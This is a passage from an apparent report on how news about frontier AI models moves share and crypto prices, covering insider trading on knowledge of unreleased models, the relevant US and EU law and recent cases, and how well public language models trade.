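Each company had recovered 30% to 40% of its early loss by then, but the recovery went no further. Nath (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler fell about 6%, and that a fund of cybersecurity shares fell 4.5%.

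The S&P 500 also fell 1.7% that day, according to the Associated Press (2026). The fund's abnormal return was therefore about −2.8% with a beta of 1, or about −2.0% with a beta of 1.5. Between a third and a little over half of the fund's fall may have been unrelated to Mythos.

Anthropic officially announced Mythos on April 7 and withheld it from general release. Two days later an index of US software companies fell 3.1%, according to *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (Chauhan and Carew, 2026). Workday, Adobe, Salesforce and other software firms lost between 3.7% and 6.8%. Investors apparently cared more about the evidence of what the model could do than about the delay, which should have raised these share prices. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, said the flaws Mythos had found showed both the weakness of current software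 and the progress of AI against older software companies.

The two-day gap weakens this interpretation. A one-day window on April 7 would miss the fall, and a longer one would include other news. On April 9, for example, the brokerage BTIG downgraded Zscaler, which lost 8.6%. Another analyst, Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers, pointed to renewed worries about private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks).

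### The withheld models of late November

Mills reported at 5:45 a.m. New York time on Tuesday, November 24, nearly four hours before the stock market opened, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered their strongest models too dangerous to release. By the end of the day Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial public offering price of $83, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026). Nvidia fell 5.86% and CoreWeave, which rents out data centers for AI, fell nearly 12%, while the S&P 500 lost only 0.5%. A delay in releasing models should hurt all three companies.

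ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reported that AI shares had already been falling the week before on worries that the boom might be over. Then on Monday, November 23, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the shares jumped 31.48%. They fell 5.9% on Tuesday, which left them up about 24% over the two days. An event study that ignored Huang's return could find a large loss or a large gain, depending on whether its window included Monday.

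News coverage also offered other explanations for the fall in AI shares. *Dow Brushes Off Tech Rout, Tariff Worries to Add 423 Points* (Venema, 2026) cited worries about AI and tariffs. *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026) said Monday's surge in AI shares had fizzled. An Allianz strategist quoted by Xinhua blamed concerns about data-center spending and inflation. AI shares slid again on Wednesday morning, this time coinciding with inflation figures and new tariff proposals (Betz, *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises*, 2026). The market had recovered most of its early losses by the close (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*, 2026), though nobody had retracted the claims about unsafe models.

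Anthropic's own shares should be the best test, but they had traded for two weeks at most, since the company was still amending its listing documents on November 10. That is too short a history to estimate a beta. A researcher could compare Anthropic with similar companies instead, but the same report may have moved their shares too.

The evidence therefore neither shows that the report moved prices nor rules it out. Pre-market trading records could help, because a sharp fall in AI shares just after 5:45 a.m. would be hard to explain by tariffs or Monday's surge. The report also didn't announce a delay, so investors had to guess how long the models would stay internal. OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 would be better for studying delays, since the company announced it and the date is certain.

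### Justified repricing and overshoot

A large negative abnormal return is a justified repricing if the model is likely to take the company's customers. It can also be an overshoot, a fall larger than the available information supports, perhaps because traders acted on a rumor or read only a headline. An event study measures the size of the fall but not whether it was justified, so an assessor needs other evidence.

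One approach is to work out what investors would have to believe to justify a given price change. Suppose that mainframes and the consulting around them make up 30% of IBM's value. An abnormal return of −12% is then justified if investors expect IBM to lose 40% of that business, since 0.4 × 30% = 12%. An engineer who has replaced COBOL systems could judge whether such a loss is plausible without knowing anything about share prices.

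How much of the news was new also matters. Gong's references include an Anthropic webinar from August 2025, six months before the blog post, on modernizing old systems at financial firms. Some of what investors learned on February 23 was therefore already public. Either they had overlooked it or they were reacting to the attention the post received.

The same question arises with the Mythos leak. ShareCompare reported that the bank Berenberg saw the functions under discussion as not new in principle, because Claude already helped programmers find and fix flaws. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Stephens thought a model like Mythos might increase cyber threats rather than reduce the need for security. On that view, security shares should have risen. They did rise in December 2026, when the news about encryption sent bitcoin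 down. An assessor who assumes that a model with strong cyber skills will always hurt security companies could therefore get even the direction of the price move wrong.

A later rebound is a sign of overshoot. The rapid recovery from the early lows on March 27 suggests that the first sellers overreacted. IBM's shares did not rebound in the same way in the short run. They regained only 0.94% in after-hours trading, and Gong's group of vendors lost a little more over the next two days. Nvidia's fall in January 2025 looks like an overshoot in hindsight, because Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline in the following 18 months. But investors could not have known this at the time, so their fear may have been reasonable.

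Even a justified repricing can cause trouble if borrowers or lenders depend on the falling shares. Software shares fell almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, according to BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026). Private credit funds had lent more than $500 billion to companies that sell software by subscription, or 19% of their direct loans. Shares in listed private credit funds fell about 10% on average, and those of funds with more software loans fell about 5 percentage points more than the rest. The loans are harder to sell than shares, so a supervisor who watches only the stock market would notice the strain late.

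### Averages over many releases

The episodes above are well known because prices fell, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 100 announcements have no effect on an industry whose daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%. About two will still coincide with a fall of more than 4%, and journalists will probably link those falls to the announcements. To avoid this bias, a researcher has to choose events by a rule that ignores prices.

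Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimated how share prices react to model releases from the leading AI developers. They ranked companies by how closely their shares moved with growth in the use of AI models. Over the five days around a release, shares in the most exposed companies returned 1.7% more than shares in the least exposed. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The most exposed companies also did better in weeks without a major release, so part of the gap was not a response to the news.

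This average is much smaller than the falls that made headlines. Both can be accurate, because a release can help most AI-exposed companies while ruining the prospects of a few. But an assessor who takes IBM's fall as typical will probably overestimate the effect of an ordinary announcement.

A rule for choosing events still leaves room for judgment. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell around the release of mostly closed models, which only the developer can run. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models that anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero. Many of the event windows also overlapped because releases came so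 close together, so Björkegren assumed that the effects of different releases add up.

Björkegren's windows began 15 trading days before each release, partly to allow for leaks. Traders may learn of a release early. For example, a betting market on the date of GPT-5 began to move before the launch. Leaks are a bigger problem for unreleased models, since staff and partners can know about a capability for months. If a share drifts down 4% while they trade and falls another 6% when the public hears, a one-day window captures only the 6%. A longer window would capture both declines, but also more unrelated news.

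An event study of capability news leaves out any capability that a developer keeps secret. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the same gap in studies of data breaches, which omit unannounced breaches. It also warns that an event study measures the cost that the market expects from an incident rather than the actual cost.

### From past falls to an estimate

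There is no standard way to turn these episodes into a forecast, so this calculation is only a suggestion. Suppose an unreleased model can do the main work of five listed companies worth a combined $300 billion. If their shares fell 2.8%, as the cybersecurity fund did after the Mythos leak (after subtracting the market's return), the companies would lose about $8 billion in value. If their shares fell 12.1%, as IBM's did, they would lose about $36 billion.

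The lower figure comes from a leak that gave investors little detail, so a full demonstration of the model could have a larger effect. The higher figure comes from a company that attracted attention because its shares fell so far, so it is better used as a bad case than as a central estimate. The assessor should report both figures, name the five companies, and state how much business each would have to lose to the model to justify the fall in its shares. Neither figure measures the cost to the economy as a whole, because the companies' customers may save as much as the shareholders lose.

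## Preventing trading on inside knowledge of a model

Anyone who knew on Friday, February 20, 2026, that Anthropic was about to publish its COBOL post could have bet against IBM's shares and gained 13% by Monday's close. If that person worked at Anthropic, US law would probably treat the bet as fraud, even though the secret belonged to Anthropic rather than IBM. An outsider who guessed that such a post was coming would have broken no law, because only the employee had a duty to keep the information confidential. A developer that wants to prevent insider trading therefore has to know who has early information about its models and what each of those people has promised.

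### Who knows early

Contracts vary, so the last two columns of this table give typical examples.

| Group | What they may learn early | What may bind them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Test results, launch dates, decisions to delay or cancel | Employment contract and company policies |
| Contractors | Parts of the above, depending on their task | Confidentiality clause |
| Outside evaluators | Dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards | Confidentiality agreement, sometimes a ban on owning the developer's shares |
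| Limited-release customers | What the model can do, flaws in suppliers' software | Terms of access |
| Private investors | Plans for new models, revenue forecasts | Confidentiality agreement, if they signed one |
| Cloud suppliers | Size and timing of training runs | Supply contract |
| Briefed officials | Security threats, sometimes before the affected companies | Official duties and secrecy laws |

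In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Buck and Anders give a median guess that working inside a leading AI company is as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff whom Buck asked gave similar answers. Buck and Anders also think that a technical employee has more than half of the information that a chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks. If so, trading rules that cover only executives would miss most of the people with valuable knowledge.

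The estimate concerns information that helps make AI safer, so it is only a rough guide for trading. A typical investor is probably further behind than Buck, who hears a lot of industry gossip. But much of what insiders know, such as how a company trains a model's character, would hardly affect a share price. Buck and Anders think the insiders' lead has shrunk on capabilities, which matter more to traders. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it and kept its o1 model secret for ten months, whereas Anthropic published test results for Mythos within weeks of deploying it internally. Buck and Anders expect the lead to grow again if one company gets so far ahead that competition no longer pushes it to release its models.

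Even a few weeks' lead can be valuable, but the insider also has to predict how investors will react, which is hard. Cybersecurity shares fell on the news of Mythos in March and rose on the encryption news in December. A bet on a model's release date avoids this difficulty because it pays out if the model is released on time, whatever investors think of it. That may be why the known cases involve prediction markets, where people bet on events, rather than share trading. It may also be because some of these markets record every bet publicly, which makes suspicious bets easier to spot.

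### The law for each kind of asset

The main rule for US shares is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids deceit in connection with buying or selling a security. The rule does not mention insider trading, but courts have applied it to people who trade on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty. The simplest case is an employee who sells the employer's own shares, such as an Anthropic researcher who sells Anthropic shares after learning of a serious delay.

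The Supreme Court extended the rule to other companies' shares in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. O'Hagan had no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using their confidential information. This misappropriation theory covers the Anthropic employee who bets against IBM, because the employee deceives Anthropic.

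*SEC v. Panuwat* applied insider-trading law to a trade in a company that the inside information was not about. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned in 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar drug company that had no part in the deal, and he made about $107,000 when its shares rose. A jury found him liable in 2024. Medivation's policy had told staff not to use its confidential information to trade in other listed companies, which helped the SEC prove a breach of duty. The verdict leaves open how similar two companies must be for such a trade to be illegal. That question matters for AI because news of one model can affect whole industries.

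An unfinished result can also be material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. Suppose early tests suggest a 20% chance that a model can replace a company's main product, which would cut the share price by 30%. The expected fall is 6%, enough to interest most investors. So a researcher can't assume that trading is safe just because the tests are unfinished.

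If any federal market regulator has authority over bitcoin and event contracts (the bets sold on prediction markets), it is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Its Rule 180.1, modeled on Rule 10b-5, forbids fraud in connection with commodities, futures and swaps. The CFTC and several courts treat bitcoin as a commodity. The relevant kind of swap is a contract whose payout depends on a future event with economic consequences. Rule 180.1 permits some trading on private knowledge, such as by a farmer who knows that the harvest is poor. As with shares, such trading is usually illegal when it breaches a duty to whoever supplied the information.

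Under the STOCK Act of 2012, members of Congress, their staff, and employees of the executive and judicial branches owe a duty of trust to the government and the public over nonpublic information they get through their work. A further rule, known as the Eddie Murphy Rule, bars anyone with access to the government's confidential information, including people who don't work for the government, from using it to trade futures, options or swaps. The CFTC first used the rule in 2026, against a soldier, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*.

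European Union law is stricter because it doesn't depend on a breach of duty. The Market Abuse Regulation covers shares and other financial instruments traded in the EU, and the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers cryptocurrencies traded there. Both ban people from trading on precise, price-sensitive, non-public information if they know, or ought to know, that it is inside information. Both apply even if the trader is outside the EU. A bet on a model's release date would fall under the Market Abuse Regulation only if it counted as a financial instrument with a link to an EU market, which is doubtful for a contract on an offshore website.

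### Cases so far

In the only public case of an AI developer punishing someone for betting on its secrets, OpenAI fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff about the firing in 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so it is unclear whether they concerned a model release. Slashdot also reports that analysts had flagged 77 positions as suspicious. Such flags rely on patterns, like a new account making a large, well-timed bet, and can't show who placed the bet or why.

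Prosecutors have charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering in a case about search data, not an AI model. The complaint says he used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" and then bet on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses cryptocurrency, under the name AlphaRaccoon. One of his bets was on the year's most-searched person. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The charges remain allegations. The CFTC filed a civil complaint on the same day in May 2026, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets*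 (2026) says the CFTC is seeking repayment of the profits, fines and a trading ban.

The soldier's case concerns government secrets. Gannon Van Dyke helped plan the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he bet about $34,000 on Polymarket that Maduro would lose power and that US forces would enter Venezuela. He allegedly placed 13 bets in the week before the raid and made about $400,000, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, PBS reported, and his trial was due to open on December 7.

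Both men argue that their bets were gambling rather than swaps, which would put the bets outside Rule 180.1. Van Dyke's lawyer told the court that a swap must have a direct connection to an economic outcome. Judge Margaret Garnett replied by asking about Venezuela's oil wealth (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Prosecutors call the contracts "inherently economic" and say they are swaps even under the test set by a federal appeals court (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). Spagnuolo's lawyers say the government's definition would turn a charity raffle into a financial instrument.

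Courts have not settled whether event contracts are swaps. In November another federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on the platform Novig are not (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). The court in Van Dyke's case left the issue for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). No court has ruled on a contract on the release of a leading AI model, but such a contract seems more likely to count as a swap than one on a football match or a search ranking, because these releases can move the shares of large companies.

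Spagnuolo also disputes that US law applies to him. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), he is an Italian citizen who was living in Zurich, and a nominally Panama-based company runs Polymarket's main market, which is closed to Americans. *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* (Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin, 2026) describes the limited reach of US law as a threshold problem for such cases. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) notes that the complaint contains few allegations linking him to the United States. AI developers have research offices in London and Zurich, so the outcome will affect many of their staff.

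The wire fraud charges don't depend on the definition of a swap, but they require a victim who lost money or property. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential business information is its property. Spagnuolo's lawyers answer that the search data had no commercial value to Google. Van Dyke's lawyers argue that government secrets are not property. They have some support from *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), in which the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's plans for a regulation were not its property.

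Former employees may also profit from what they know. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness after leaving the company in 2024. There is no public evidence that the fund has traded on confidential information, and using general expertise in AI is legal. Buck and Anders estimate that most of what a departing employee knows about coming models would be out of date within months. Fresh tips from former colleagues are a greater danger. Buck reports that researchers at AI companies occasionally volunteer what seem to be important company secrets, and investors with friends at these companies might hear such secrets too.

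### Four people and a broken signature scheme

Suppose a researcher at a US developer uses an unreleased model to find a weakness in bitcoin's signature scheme. The developer tells the government and a few infrastructure companies in confidence. When the news becomes public, bitcoin falls from $58,868 to $43,200, as it did in December 2026. The four people below are invented, and the judgments about them are based on the rules above, not settled law.

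The researcher shorts $50,000 of bitcoin futures before the announcement and makes about $13,300. This trade probably violates Rule 180.1, because bitcoin is a commodity, the information is clearly material, and the researcher has deceived the employer by using its secret for private gain. It is no defense that the researcher found the weakness personally, because work done for the developer normally belongs to the developer. Prosecutors could add wire fraud, though the defense might borrow Spagnuolo's argument and say that a finding the developer never meant to sell had no commercial value. MiCA would also forbid the trade if the researcher sold actual bitcoin, which trades on EU platforms.

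An executive at one of the briefed companies might own shares in a listed cryptocurrency exchange and sell them after the briefing. Shares are securities, so Rule 10b-5 applies. The exchange earns its money from cryptocurrency trading, so the information is material to its shares. That link is closer than the one between Medivation and Incyte. It is less clear whether the executive owed the developer a duty. Under an SEC rule, a promise of confidentiality creates one. But in a case against the investor Mark Cuban, a Texas judge held in 2009 that the SEC also had to show a promise not to trade. An appeals court set that ruling aside without settling the point, and a jury later cleared Cuban. The executive would still face liability for deceiving their own employer, which received the briefing for security work. The case would be simpler if the executive worked for the exchange itself, because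 executives owe a duty to their own company's shareholders.

The official's legal position depends partly on what they trade. Selling the exchange's shares would breach Rule 10b-5, because the STOCK Act imposes the necessary duty. Shorting bitcoin futures would breach the Eddie Murphy Rule. That rule covers only futures, options and swaps, so if the official sold coins they already owned, prosecutors would have to rely on Rule 180.1. They could also charge theft of government information, as they did with Van Dyke, but the dispute over whether government secrets are property would then matter. Judge Garnett's comments suggest that courts may give such distinctions little weight. She described the "core criminality" in Van Dyke's case as an official's use of confidential or classified information, and said "the swap is just part of it".

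The outsider reads rumors that AI has broken encryption, guesses that they are partly true and shorts bitcoin. This is legal in the United States because the outsider owes nobody a duty and has deceived nobody. If the rumor came from the researcher, however, the outsider could be liable. Under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), people who trade on a tip are liable if the insider breached a duty by giving it for a personal benefit and they knew or should have known about the breach. The benefit can be the pleasure of giving a gift to a friend. EU law does not require a personal benefit. A vague rumor is probably not precise enough to be inside information there, but a message that named the signature scheme and the date of the announcement would be. An outsider who invented a rumor to profit from the fall could be guilty of fraud or market manipulation in either place.

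### Controls and how they fail

AI developers have published little about their trading rules. OpenAI's spokesperson said its policies prohibit employees from using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Google had confidentiality and ethics policies, and prosecutors say Spagnuolo certified that he understood them. Reuters reported on July 23, citing The Information, that Anthropic was considering whether to require all employees to sell its shares through preset trading plans after its listing. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

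A need-to-know list names everyone who has a piece of information and limits access to those who need it for their work. It deters people from trading and gives investigators a place to start, but it can easily fail if the information is kept where all staff can see it. According to The Block's *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data* (2026), Google said the search data was in a tool open to all employees. The "confidential" label therefore did not limit which employees could see it. At an AI developer, a shared page of test results or a company-wide chat about a new model could expose information in the same way. The list should therefore record who knows of the finding, not just who can use the model.

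Many listed companies ban staff from trading for a set period before they publish quarterly results. Tests of a model, however, can reveal a surprising capability on any day. A developer could start a ban when it discovers something material and end it a day or two after the announcement. But if it never announces the model, the ban has no clear end date. Staff who depend on selling shares for part of their income would press for exceptions, and a permanent ban would be hard to enforce.

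Preset trading plans are meant to solve this problem. An employee schedules sales in advance, while they have no material nonpublic information, and then cannot change the schedule in response to news. SEC rules require ordinary employees to wait at least 30 days before the first sale. If insiders are about 2.5 months ahead of the public, however, someone could learn of a serious delay, set up a plan, wait 30 days and still sell more than a month before the news came out. That would be illegal, but the sales would look routine unless someone checked what the employee knew when they set up the plan. The plans also cover only the developer's own shares, so they would not have stopped a bet against IBM.

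Investment banks keep a restricted list of other companies' securities that staff may not trade. A developer could add IBM before publishing a post about COBOL, or a payment supplier after finding a flaw in its software. But every employee who sees the addition can infer that something is about to happen to that company. The developer can avoid this by keeping the list secret and requiring pre-clearance, under which staff ask a compliance officer before each trade. The officer then has to know about the finding, so one more person has the secret, and an employee who is refused may guess that news is coming. A careless approval is worse, because the misappropriation theory depends on deceiving the source of the information. An employee who fully described the trade and its basis to the developer, and got permission, might escape liability under that theory.

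Betting on prediction markets needs explicit rules because staff may not think of it as trading. Intelligize reports that Davis Wright Tremaine recommends banning bets on outcomes tied to the employer, extending pre-clearance to prediction markets and requiring people in sensitive roles to disclose their accounts. GoDaddy and Seagate have updated their policies, and Apple restricts both employees and contractors, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). A developer should also ban bets on rivals' releases, since staff often hear about them through friends or shared suppliers.

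These rules rely on honesty, because an employee can open an account under a false name or ask a friend to place the bet. The platforms catch some offenders themselves. The YouTube star MrBeast fired a video editor after the exchange Kalshi accused the editor of insider trading on about $4,000 of bets (Pollard, 2026, *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*). Investigators say Spagnuolo moved about $5 million through a series of exchanges and a privacy service. They identified him through an earlier transfer of $149,980 to an account he had opened with his Italian identity card, according to InGame. A more careful trader might not have left such a link.

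Most of these controls don't cover evaluators, customers and suppliers, who work for other organizations, so the developer has to rely on the access contract. Given the uncertainty that Cuban's case exposed, the contract should forbid trading as well as disclosure. It should cover cryptocurrencies, event contracts and other companies' shares, and it should last until the information is public, even if the project ends first. The recipient's employer should also agree to keep its own list of who has seen the information, since the developer can't tell who else is told after a briefing.

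## Deciding whether a developer may trade with its own model

A developer whose unreleased model forecasts prices better than anyone else's could sell access to it, keep it private and trade with it, or sell exclusive access to one hedge fund for a share of the profits. Rules against insider trading by staff would not prevent any of this, because the company itself would be placing or approving the trades.

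### Who has raised the possibility

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, wrote in March 2026 that financial markets would be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI, and that the first company to build one would "almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could" (quoted in gentic.news, *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret*, 2026). Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects the same secrecy around any AI trading strategy that works (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

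If they are right, unexplained trading profits could be an early sign of very capable AI, but the sign would be hard to interpret. Among 10,000 funds, about ten will have a one-in-a-thousand year by luck. Some firms also earn enormous profits without a superhuman model. *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍* (桦林舞王, 2026) reports that Jane Street, a trading firm, made $39.6 billion from trading in 2025. Profits would be stronger evidence if they went to a developer or its close partner, came from several unrelated markets and lasted for years. Anthropic would have to report large trading gains in its accounts because its shares are listed, but a private fund with exclusive access to its model might not have to disclose its results.

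No developer is publicly known to trade with an unreleased model, and none appears to have promised not to. Google DeepMind has come closest to trading with one. In 2015 it began talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, about applying AI to trading, and it later pursued the idea alone with more than 20 researchers and engineers. Its AI sometimes beat the market in simulations, but the project gradually ended. Former employees said that markets proved difficult even for AI and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had other priorities. The models of that period were much weaker than today's, so the project's failure is poor evidence of what a developer could do now.

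In China, the AI developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Liang Wenfeng runs both. There is no public evidence that the fund trades with unreleased DeepSeek models. DeepSeek publishes its main models for anyone to download, so any advantage the fund got from early access would last only until the next release.

American developers have commercial ties to trading firms too. Anthropic is helping the hedge fund Millennium build an AI risk analyst to inform its human risk managers, 金融界 reported in August 2026, and Hedgeweek reported in September that Anthropic had partnered with another fund, ExodusPoint. Neither fund is known to have a model that its competitors can't buy. The trading firm Jane Street owns Anthropic shares, which it bought for almost $100 million in 2024 when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake. The shares don't give Jane Street access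 to unreleased models, but they mean both companies could profit from an exclusive deal.

### How well public models trade

Every published test used publicly available models, so the results are at best a lower limit on what an unreleased model could do. The best-known test is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, which ended on November 3, 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money for just over two weeks. Together they lost 30% of their money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek's model with $10,489, but the other four lost between 42% and 59%, according to the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

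Nof1 then gave eight models $10,000 each in four two-week contests on US technology shares. The models' instructions varied by contest; for example, they were told to trade defensively in one and to use a lot of borrowed money in another. ThinkAdvisor reports that the models lost about a third of the total and made a profit in only 6 of 32 results. If coin tosses had decided the results and trading had cost nothing, about 16 would have been profitable.

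Frequent trading is a likely reason for the poor results. Under the same instructions, Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok 4.20, which had the best result, made 158. If each trade had cost $2 in fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, these costs would have taken 28% of Qwen's money and 3% of Grok's. The 32 results also overlap in time and in the shares traded, so one bad fortnight for technology shares could have lowered many of them at once.

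Models have done no better with options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. *LiveOption* (2026), published in September, reported negative typical returns in every task. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 trading contests and found a profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. Having a profitable model in every contest doesn't prove skill, because if eight models each have an even chance of making a profit, at least one will do so more than 99% of the time.

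A contest of two weeks is also too short to detect ordinary skill. Investors measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest on cash divided by the volatility of returns. Over *T* years, the statistical strength of a trader's record is roughly

*t* = *S*√*T*

where *S* is the yearly Sharpe ratio and a *t* of about 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out luck. An excellent fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach it. To reach it in two weeks, a model would need a Sharpe ratio of about 10. The contests therefore make it unlikely that public models have spectacular skill when they trade alone, but a model could have a valuable edge and still lose. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) adds that the same model can trade very differently from one run to the next, even with settings meant to remove randomness, which makes any single live run unreliable.

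Backtests, which replay a strategy on past prices, are a misleading way to extend a language model's trading record, because the model's training data include what happened next. A model asked how it would have traded in March 2020, for example, was trained on text describing that month's crash in share prices. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that language models could recall exact past values of economic and financial data. Telling a model to ignore later information did not stop it from using it, and hiding names and dates often failed because the model inferred them from context.

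Newer tests try to measure the problem. KTD-FIN, one of the benchmarks in the survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), controls for what a model remembers about particular shares and dates, then separates gains due to the whole market from gains due to picking the right shares. Results also depend on assumptions about trading. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) ran 12 strategies on identical simulated prices and found that changing only the rules for when and how orders went through changed the rankings. A developer's newest model would be especially hard to backtest, because training on more recent data leaves fewer months that the model hasn't seen. The developer would probably have to trade small sums in real markets first, which takes time and might reveal what it was doing.

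Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) tested a different skill, turning news into trades. For each of 15 days between 2008 and 2022, four models saw the next day's Wall Street Journal front page, with market moves blacked out, and bet on US shares and government bonds. The standard version of Claude got the direction right 61% of the time and a stronger version 68%. Claude and ChatGPT did about as well as five top professional traders. Elm monitored most models' reasoning to check that they weren't relying on remembered prices, but memory may still have helped, because their training data covered all 15 days.

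The models' weakness was the size of their bets. The standard versions staked on average 7 to 12 times their wealth on shares. Repeated large bets can lose money even when the average return is positive, because a trader who loses 50% needs a 100% gain to recover. The growth rate is roughly the average return minus half the variance. For the stronger version of Gemini, Elm's figures give

0.083 − 0.533²/2 ≈ −0.06

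so a model with an average daily return of 8.3% should expect to shrink its wealth by about 6% a day. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of agents in real use, also lists position sizes that ignored volatility among its findings. This fault looks fixable. When Elm had the models read its book on investment sizing, all four made smaller bets and ended with a profit.

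Some evidence suggests that better models help with trading. ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, on a benchmark run by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, whose founder says that scores tend to rise with each new release. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, says that models' progress in mathematics means they can plausibly help with research on trading strategies. However, a strong model does not protect a fund from a bad bet. Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, reports that Situational Awareness, the hedge fund founded by a former OpenAI researcher, spends that amount on Claude but lost 65% in a quarter. The fund had bet heavily on companies that build AI infrastructure, so the loss may be due more to that bet than to Claude.

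Professional firms don't rely on the developers' general models to predict prices. Jane Street and its rival Hudson River Trading train their own models on years of market data, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, which says even Mythos isn't good enough for the task. Jane Street also has to respond in under 100 nanoseconds to compete in its fastest trading, and a large language model might take a million times longer. A developer would therefore have to look for trades that pay off over minutes, days or months, and would probably need data and trading systems that it doesn't have. It could get both by working with a fund, so an exclusive deal with one is more plausible than the developer setting up its own trading desk.

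### Where an edge runs out

Even a model that forecasts well can't earn unlimited profits, because buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down. Researchers have found that the effect of a large order follows a simple rule:

*I* ≈ *Y*σ√(*Q*/*V*)

Here *I* is the percentage by which the order moves the price, σ is the asset's daily volatility, *Q* is the size of the order and *V* is the value traded in a normal day. *Y* is a constant of about 1. Because of the square root, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) found that the rule held closely across individual shares and traders in eight years of data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

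Suppose a model correctly predicts that a share will rise by 0.5% more than other investors expect. About $1 billion of the share trades each day, and its daily volatility is 2%. For simplicity, the example assumes that the developer pays the full price impact on everything it buys and that selling costs nothing.

| Order | Price impact | Edge left | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.06% | 0.44% | $4,400 |
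| $10 million | 0.20% | 0.30% | $30,000 |
| $27.8 million | 0.33% | 0.17% | $46,300 |
| $62.5 million | 0.50% | 0% | $0 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | −0.13% | −$132,000 |

An order of $62.5 million, about 6% of a day's trading, only breaks even, and the most profitable order is less than half that size. If selling costs as much as buying, the break-even order falls to $15.6 million and the best possible profit falls to about $11,600.

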